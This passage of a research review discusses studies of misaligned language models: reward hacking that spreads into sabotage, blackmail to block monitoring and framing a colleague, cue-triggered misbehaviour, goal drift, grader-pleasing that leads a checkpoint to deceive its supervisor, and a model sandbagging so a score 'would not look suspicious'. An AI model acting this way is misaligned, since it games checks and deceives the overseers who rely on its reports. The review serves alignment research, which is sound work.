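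So consistency doesn't require merging, though an agent can merge its goals if it has a reason to. It is unclear how much of this applies to trained networks. These arguments assume committee members that have full sets of preferences, can foresee offers and can make agreements. A shard can't make agreements, and may be no more than a few triggered habits. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could take the place of agreements by adjusting an agent's preferences in advance, but training only responds to conflicts that reduce reward. It removed the pull of the corner from Elliott's agent, which kept losing reward because of it. Most of the two-goal agents in Brown and Young's main analysis had no such conflict during training, yet their choices were still roughly consistent, apparently because the separate pulls added together.

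## Language models whose misbehaviour depends on the setting

Language models make it easier than maze agents do to test whether a learned tendency is strongest in settings like those where it was learned, because researchers can train a behaviour in one kind of task and look for it in another. Several studies have produced models that behave well in ordinary chat but badly when something in the task resembles their earlier training.

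### From cheating on code to sabotage

The main case is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic paper in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The researchers gave the models information about the cheats in advance, either through hints in the prompt or through invented documents. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, but the grader received only the answer.

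Models that learned to cheat to pass tests also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests. Their misbehaviour included sabotaging AI safety research, cooperating with malicious people and reasoning about harmful goals (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour leads to a much broader kind. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code started praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

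MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the cheating models a standard form of safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests. In some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task rather than answering a question, up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 30 of 100 such tests would still misbehave in up to 21.

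Shard theory fits this result well. In the corridor example, training without red objects left the pull towards them unchanged, and here training on chat mostly changed behaviour in chat. But poor generalisation of the safety training could equally explain the result, without assuming separate influences inside the model.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They took 103 coding problems and made the test cases wrong, so a correct program would fail. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models cheated almost every time.

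The researchers then averaged ten measures of misalignment. In one test, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain a larger role at the firm by framing a colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use blackmail to block a new system for monitoring it. The five models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat and didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to, so practice at coding can't be the cause.

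### Inoculation prompting

The most effective remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that requests or excuses the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove it afterwards. The Anthropic models still learned to cheat, but their wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

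Inoculation also worked for Jose and Stastny. Their inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that an earlier replication with other open models found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the details of training.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain both the problem and the remedy in terms of character. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its pretraining text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would respond that way. Someone who puts security holes in code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who does it on request may just be following instructions. They compare the second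 case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

One possible explanation uses the policy gradient and doesn't involve characters. In a made-up example, the score for an unwanted behaviour is a + b·c, where c is 1 if the inoculation prompt is present and 0 otherwise. The formula from the corridor example turns this score into a probability. If a starts at −4, the behaviour occurs 2% of the time. Training without the prompt until the score reaches 4 raises a by 8, and the behaviour then occurs 98% of the time in every setting.

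Now suppose the model already tends to follow instructions, so the prompt adds 6 from the start. The score begins at 2 and has to rise by only 2 more, which the gradient divides equally between a and b. Without the prompt, the score is −3 and the behaviour occurs 5% of the time. This resembles the blocking effect in the maze agents.

Training has strengthened the link between the prompt and the behaviour by 1, and the calculation predicts that this will also affect harmless prompts similar enough to activate the link. If such a prompt contains no request for the behaviour, the score becomes −2 and the rate rises to 12%.

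### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found side effects of this kind. They trained models on written examples rather than by reinforcement learning, then asked them open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They asked the same questions again with a cue from the training data. These are some of their results for two OpenAI models:

| Training | Cue added in testing | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
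|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | Answer formatted as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Answer formatted as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Request for class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

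The fish recipes are the closest parallel to the blue walls in the corridor example. In training, a recipe was poisonous if and only if it contained fish. In testing, a mention of fishing or the sea was enough to bring out harmful answers to questions that weren't about food. The behaviour depended on a cue that had no bearing on what a good answer would be. As with the blue walls, though, the model might have learned to treat fish as a sign that someone wants a harmful answer. The rates were also low, and other sea-themed questions produced fewer misaligned answers (4.3% for the quick-buck question and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party).

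The third row is weaker evidence for lasting tendencies than it may seem. After later training on 10,000 harmless conversations, the misalignment rate was only 0.41% when the cue was present, and most of the misalignment came from two of the eight questions. This training came much closer to removing the behaviour than Anthropic's chat training did on agentic tasks, possibly because Dubiński and colleagues tested their models with questions, which are more like chat than agentic tasks are.

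In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions asked for answers in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs, as long as the test had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

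With the inoculation prompt restored, the nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. They also did so at substantial rates after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt, and after "When roleplaying, be funny!" The results varied widely between training runs. After the roleplaying prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the behaviour back.

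It isn't clear how far this applies to Anthropic's models. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their models on answers the models had produced themselves, with written reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these reduces misalignment. When they trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, using its own answers rather than another model's cut misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data cut it from 18.4% to 3.1%. Much of that drop may come from the format, because misalignment was only 6.3% when they removed the reasoning but kept its empty markers. Cheating on a test may also be less strongly associated with evil than lying or being Hitler.

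However, MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75 to 90% reduction without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't show how the models would behave if a user's instructions resembled that prompt. When they added an inoculation prompt only after the answers had been recorded, then trained on the result, misalignment persisted, especially on agentic tests.

### Goals assigned in a prompt

A language model's instructions can also conflict with pressures from its surroundings. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and the available stocks made it impossible to do both.

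The main drift score measures how far pressure reduces the share of an agent's budget that it invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The pressure came from news articles and emails by investors and staff, none of which directly told the agent to change its goal.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted from it over 30 rounds of trading. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the model that this was its only goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

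Changing course was harder for the models. In a second test, the prompt told them to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, but after 64 rounds with added pressure it often failed to sell the ones it already had, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of this failure.

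Arike and colleagues propose that the models were imitating their own earlier actions. To rule out the length of the text as the cause, they replaced the profit phase with one piece of text repeated to the same length, which caused much less drift. They also kept the agent's investments but deleted its record of how it had made them, and drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase. This is good evidence that the record matters. To test imitation directly, they filled the record with meaningless replies. Models did worse as the number of these replies grew, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, although they later describe imitation as the primary cause.

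*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in the same simulation. Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then had them take over after GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

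Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt halfway through a run, from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first. Some other failures may have been misunderstandings. Several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell old stocks, and GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the goal applied to existing investments too. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to rank patients, most models recovered well.

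These experiments provide little evidence about goals formed by training, because the model's weights stay the same throughout a run and the goal it drifts from is a sentence in its prompt. The agent could drift by copying the last 30 rounds of the transcript, without having a lasting desire for profit or clean air.

Training may still affect which way a model drifts. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more realistic programming work, where agents were much more likely to break an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. Here a trained tendency conflicts with an assigned goal, and the setting affects which one the agent follows. A single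 set of values that includes both security and obedience could produce the same pattern.

### Characters, cues and imitation

Imitation of earlier text is the easiest rival explanation to separate from the others. It accounts for much of the goal drift, but it can't explain why a model gives harmful answers in a new conversation with no examples of misbehaviour. The fish-recipe model must have acquired that tendency during training.

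The idea that models just follow cues about what someone is asking for is more plausible, because it explains why an inoculated model misbehaves when the inoculation prompt returns. It doesn't explain why an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters would make a model claim to be Hitler, at least if "following" means doing what the words say. In a separate experiment with insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts, such as one describing the model as truth-seeking, brought out misalignment in inoculated models but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code, so the inoculated models' training had created this sensitivity.

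A subtler version of this explanation remains possible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two proposals that do not require the model to adopt a character. Wyse and colleagues propose that training on insecure code makes a model follow instructions more readily and also see hostile intent in them. Minegishi and colleagues propose that the effects of training spread between features that lie close together inside the network because they often occurred together in pretraining.

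The best evidence for characters comes from inside the models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for features, or patterns of activation, that harmful training had strengthened in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. So the features influence behaviour and probably come from pretraining. It is less clear that they make up a character, since a feature for cruelty could have the same effects without being part of one.

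Other results suggest that any such character isn't very coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, after harmful training, models playing different roles gave more extreme answers to questionnaires and answered repeated questions less consistently. It concludes that such training can damage a model's ability to tell characters apart. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns, more basically, that misaligned models' apparent recovery after a handful of good examples was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples.

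Shard theory on its own has trouble explaining why the misbehaviour is so broad, because a history of rewards for cheating on code doesn't explain why a model would become willing to frame a colleague. A shard theorist has to appeal to connections that the model learned in pretraining, which is most of what the character explanation says. But a single Assistant character can't easily explain why GPT-4o is harmful on a fishing trip but not on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues therefore describe "conditional personas", in which the cue determines which character appears. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, that training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains.

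Jose and Stastny's main experiment was a harder test of the character explanation. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then praised cheating and defended this view when challenged. If the model now treated cheating as compatible with good character, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it more misaligned. But the four models trained this way scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, above all five models that had cheated without training on the documents. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

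Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical positions it had no previous connection to did steer what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, and suggest that their own documents may have strengthened the existing link between cheating and misalignment. A defender of the character explanation could accept this, but would then have to concede that the Assistant's statements about its values are a poor guide to how further training will change it.

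A trained tendency can carry over to settings where it was not trained. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the voice of a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between two tasks. One was a task Claude likes, such as a probability problem, and the other was one it strongly dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. Asked only to continue the text, the model made the coin land on the preferred side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before its later training, which concentrated on the Assistant's own replies, usually treated the two sides as about equally likely. The preference had therefore carried over from the Assistant's replies to text in someone else's voice.

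Shard theory can accommodate both this result and the fish recipes by calling the settings similar in one case and different in the other. Predicting them would require a measure of similarity chosen in advance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible measure, the distance between a model's activations in two settings just before it responds. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to the inoculation prompt's, and this distance predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of wording did.

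## Whether language models come to pursue their grader's approval

A model that hard-codes the answers to a test may be acting out of habit or trying to please whatever scores its work. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) looked for an extreme form of the second motive. They trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks in which the model could earn reward through increasingly serious dishonesty. In an early task, it could flatter a user's political views, and in a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The last task, which they used only for testing, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

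Turner counts 8 trials out of about 33,000 in which Claude modified that code. He takes this low rate as support for his 2022 argument, because the reward function was obviously broken and Claude almost always left it alone. Denison and colleagues put more weight on Claude having modified the code at all, since they had never rewarded a model for editing its own reward.

The test would miss a model that shapes every answer to please its grader but never touches the grader's code. Turner accepts this and wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to reliably test why a model had acted as it did.

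### Pleasing the grader without cheating

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, attempts such a test. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor that watches the model as it works. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

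A reward-seeking model doesn't have to cheat, and a model that cheats doesn't have to be reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, who supervised the study, illustrates this with four cases:

| | Takes an unintended route to reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what earns reward | Hard-codes the test answers after concluding that this will score higher | Could hard-code the answers, but expects a grader to notice |
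| Doesn't reason about reward | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles because this earns points | Solves the coding task as asked |

A model that avoids cheating only because it expects to be caught behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intended, as long as someone is grading it. More varied training won't necessarily distinguish the two. A designer can repaint the door for the red-door agent, and an agent that heads for red things will lose reward. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants will earn full reward in the new environment too. Testing the model after training has the same problem, because a test usually has a grader as well.

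A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it seeks its grader's approval, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants and seeing whether it obeys isn't enough either. In one such trial, a model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between the grader's and users' wishes as a test and submitted the code that users were said to prefer.

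### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs by training it further. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as true, and the model comes to treat the claim as true. In the contrastive version, they train two copies of the model on opposite claims about what its grader rewards.

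Most of the claims concern three minor style choices in Python code: whether to build a list with a "comprehension" (a single compact line) or a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop when something goes wrong. The researchers chose these features because neither option is more correct than the other, so a model has little reason of its own to prefer one.

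In preliminary experiments, teaching each model about only one party's preferences didn't work. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a well-intentioned model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The final method therefore pairs the grader with a second party that has the opposite preference. The second party can be the users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU regulation. The regulation serves as a control because EU law has little relevance to writing code. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. About 4,600 documents describe each party's preference. One of these, a screencast script, gives a 96% pass rate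 on code-quality checks for solutions with comprehensions. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't simply imitate that behaviour.

A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate(G_f, D_¬f) − rate(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as using comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term is how often the model's code has the feature when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it has the feature when their preferences are swapped.

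Suppose a model uses comprehensions 60% of the time before it sees any documents. These made-up figures show what the gap would be for four kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 85% | 35% | +50 points |
| Follows the users | 40% | 80% | −40 points |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |
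| Uses comprehensions more after reading about them | 75% | 75% | 0 |

In the last row, reading about comprehensions makes the model use them more, no matter who wants them. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes this effect. But because the gap only compares two parties, a model that cared strongly and equally about both would also score 0.

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds rather than percentage points when they average over different features and tasks. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 80% counts about the same as a rise from 96% to 99%, because each multiplies the odds by about four (from 1:1 to 4:1 and from 24:1 to 99:1). A model that already uses a feature nearly all the time can therefore still show a large gap.

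To check that the method doesn't point to the grader for every model, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap favoured the party the model was trained to please in every comparison. The grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed.

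The user-pleasing version did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with and the training to please users had been the least effective. This is plausible, and the training did move the gap towards users. But this kind of check is less demanding if researchers can explain a failure by saying they didn't build the model they intended.

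### Checkpoints from the training of o3

The main results come from four checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run. None had been through safety training, so the results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethical problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers recorded only the style of the code.

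The checkpoints often sided with the grader, and the average gap in the grader's favour rose over the run, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. When the documents instead set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them stayed near zero or changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints hadn't just become more willing to follow any authority they had read about.

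The rise was clear on the short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller on two other sets of tasks, where the change was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of parties. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that those tasks may give the model less reason to think about graders or be less likely to remind it of the documents.

The grader gap might have grown because later checkpoints were better at remembering the documents. Suppose every checkpoint favours the grader equally, but an early one recalls the documents on a quarter of tasks and a late one on half. The grader gap would double, while the gap between two parties the model doesn't favour would stay at zero. The data roughly match this pattern, so the flat results for the other pairs can't rule out this explanation on their own. Højmark and colleagues examined it separately,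 along with the possibility that longer reasoning gives later checkpoints more chances to remember, and found that neither adequately explained the rise.

The choice of quotation marks is useful to measure because nothing is at stake, but for the same reason even a very weak tendency to please the grader could determine it. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment about honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the coding task then turns out to be impossible without it.

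| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards task completion | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70.

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after seeing documents saying that the leadership demanded honesty and the grader rewarded completion. It became much more honest only when the documents said that the grader favoured honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before, so the documents did affect its behaviour, but it made little difference which party favoured honesty. This is some evidence against the idea that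 the early checkpoint simply failed to absorb them.

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and it decides to deceive the supervisor and does. In a second test, the model has to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

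Not every measure shows the same increase. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks are short.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using tests to decide whether each solution passed. Both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so these models were a fairer check on the method than the ones they had built themselves.

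On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood separately reported that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster than Kimi and reasoned about reward more explicitly, which fits the difference in their gaps. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well, because they concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which have no obvious relevance to another company's model.

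The documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why the models changed how they build lists. The result therefore suggests that the training created or strengthened a broader tendency to satisfy a grader. It may be related to MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that models trained to cheat on code also misbehave elsewhere, though here the behaviour that spread was harmless in itself.

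A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the study, pointed out that the original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader even though it had been through safety training. Safety training evidently doesn't always remove the tendency. The figure for the original Kimi model was only 2 points, so a capable model can finish its ordinary training with hardly any measurable preference for the grader.

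### The attempt on Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released its open model Olmo 3 with the training data and checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, which they can't do with o3. In December 2026, vigji tried this comparison as a project on ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, and found no sign that reinforcement learning had made Olmo more reward-seeking. The code, documents and test outputs are public.

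One possible explanation is that the model may not be capable enough. To please its grader in this experiment, a model needs a clear idea of what the grader is and has to remember an invented fact about it during a programming task. Højmark and colleagues expect models to form a sharper idea of a grader as they grow more capable. The flagship version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, which is fairly small by current standards. Size can't be the full explanation, though, because Kimi K2.5 is much larger than gpt-oss-120b and had a much smaller gap.

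The amount of reinforcement learning may matter more. *Olmo 3.1 Think* had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning than its predecessor but was otherwise the same, and *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that the extra training roughly doubled how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. Such remarks were very rare in pretraining, became more common when the model learned to imitate example answers, almost disappeared when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and increased again with reinforcement learning. A model that notices a test isn't necessarily trying to please the grader, but it could hardly try to do so without thinking about the grader.

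If thoughts about graders were rare when Olmo's reinforcement learning began, the two-option formula would predict a long delay before they had much effect. The variety of training environments may also matter because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, following the grader scores well in many of them. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's training to compare the two models properly on either point.

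The remaining possibility is that the test didn't work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model could be due to a poor set-up rather than a lack of reward-seeking. Researchers could check this by training a version of Olmo to please its grader and running the same test on it. If that version showed a large gap, the result for the ordinary model would be good evidence that Olmo isn't reward-seeking. Otherwise, it would be weak evidence either way.

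The Olmo result makes the findings on o3 harder to generalise, but doesn't refute them. Meinke wrote two days later that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. His example is an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He argues that training can't have rewarded this particular action, so the models must have worked out for themselves that it would help them score well. He may be right about the incident, but "convergently" seems too strong, because the same method found almost nothing in Kimi before Kimi learned to cheat, and a close copy of that method found no effect in Olmo.

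### One influence among many, or the main one

Turner expected in 2022 that capable agents would have some weak values about reward but would mainly value other things. The o3 results don't fit this expectation well. The grader's approval was more than a minor consideration in at least one test, where a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise because it believed the grader wanted the task finished, even though it knew that its developers wanted honesty.

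The strength of the competing motives is less clear. These checkpoints had been trained for a long time to solve problems but had received no safety training, so they had received few rewards for keeping promises or deferring to OpenAI's leadership. A wish to please the grader might easily outweigh such weak motives and still be outweighed by values that developers had trained into the model. The behaviour of gpt-oss-120b suggests that it isn't always outweighed, but that model was choosing between styles of code and gave up nothing by pleasing the grader.

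Under shard theory, a model could learn to consider graders when it makes decisions, but this tendency should be strongest in situations like those where it earned reward. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe reward-seeking as context-dependent. A model might think about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments, and about pleasing the user in ordinary chat. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks, rather than of the model as a whole.

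This is a sensible precaution but not yet a finding. The researchers tested mostly coding tasks, where they expected the effect to be strongest, and didn't compare them with ordinary conversations. The falsified reports suggest the tendency extends somewhat beyond programming. A direct test of shard theory would measure the grader gap in settings less and less like the training environments, using documents the model recalls equally well in all settings. Shard theory predicts the gap would shrink. If it stayed the same everywhere, the model would have something closer to a single general motive.

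Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which the commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes, reports that thoughts about graders were concentrated in certain coding environments, especially those where a model could exploit the grader. The internal representations of these thoughts were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model earned less reward in training, so they had been affecting its behaviour.

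This looks much like a shard that training built in one kind of setting and that is weaker in others. But most of the behaviours that changed were superficial, such as habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. If the model behaved well only because it thought it was being graded, suppressing the representations might have caused a large increase in misbehaviour, but Anthropic saw no such increase. Awareness of the grader can therefore affect a model's work without being the reason it behaves well.

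### Approval as an end or as a means

A model could follow its grader because it values approval for its own sake. It could also seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, because scoring badly would make that goal harder to achieve. With either motive, the model would switch from loops to comprehensions on learning that the grader preferred them, so the grader gap would be the same. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

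The difference would matter most once the grader had lost its power over the model. A model that seeks approval as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it, and could pursue its other aim. A model that seeks approval for its own sake would have nothing left to aim at, and its behaviour would be hard to predict. It might keep behaving as if it were graded, or look for another source of approval.

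Offering an obvious opportunity to cheat might distinguish a model that cares about approval itself from one with a hidden long-term aim. The model with the hidden aim should refuse, because cheating would reveal a problem and might lead its developers to retrain it. By this reasoning, the checkpoint that answered 4 probably cares about approval itself, since it did not try to hide what it was doing.

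The argument is weaker than it looks. A model with a long-term aim might correctly judge that developers often release models that cheat a little, and that cheating once more would do it no harm. It might also have learned a general habit of pursuing reward, because this always served its aim during training, and no longer think about the aim when it does so. Researchers could ask the model about its motives, but a model that suspects a test may say what it thinks they want to hear.

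Under shard theory, there may be no sharp distinction between a model that thinks about graders in order to solve tasks and one that values their approval for itself. The first could become the second, much as a dog in training comes to value the sound that precedes a treat. A model could also have both motives at once, with one stronger in some contexts than in others.

### Turner's conditions

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, but this isn't directly comparable to the 70% in Turner's prediction about reward optimisers. Turner's figure refers to choosing reward over the task, whereas breaking the promise was how the model completed its task. The experiments on coding style didn't require that choice either, because the model could complete the task with either style. The request for an odd number comes closer, because the model tried to satisfy a grader instead of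 doing what the user asked, but this was a single transcript that the researchers had picked out as an example.

The behaviour seems to have come from standard training, as the condition requires. The o3 checkpoints came from a real training run, and the invented documents changed only the model's beliefs about what the grader would reward. They contained no instructions to maximise reward and no examples of other models doing so.

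The evidence is weaker for Turner's requirement that the system try to influence the reward signal. In the promise test, the model deceived a supervisor, not the grader. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of runs on certain tests, but reading a grader doesn't change the reward it gives. Redwood's models went further and edited the test files that determined whether their work passed. These files could reasonably be considered part of the reward function or part of the task it measures. Either way, Redwood's training had directly rewarded the edits, and nobody has shown that the models would prefer them to a correct solution on diverse tasks.

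Perhaps the nearest case, cited by Højmark and colleagues, comes from Anthropic's system card for an early version of Claude Mythos. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to deceive whoever assigns the score, but we can't tell from one episode what a model does 70% of the time. Turner's prediction therefore still stands, although a model can evidently care a good deal about its grader without coming close to refuting that prediction.

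His separate prediction about the cause is even further from being tested. Like Turner, the commenter on the forum post suggests that models may have learned the idea of pursuing reward from pretraining text, and adds that they might associate instructions such as "solve this correctly" with school, where pupils work for marks. The o3 results show that sensitivity to the grader grew during reinforcement learning, but not whether it would have grown in a model trained on no text about AI. Training such a model on contrastive documents couldn't easily settle this, because those documents would be its first text about graders.
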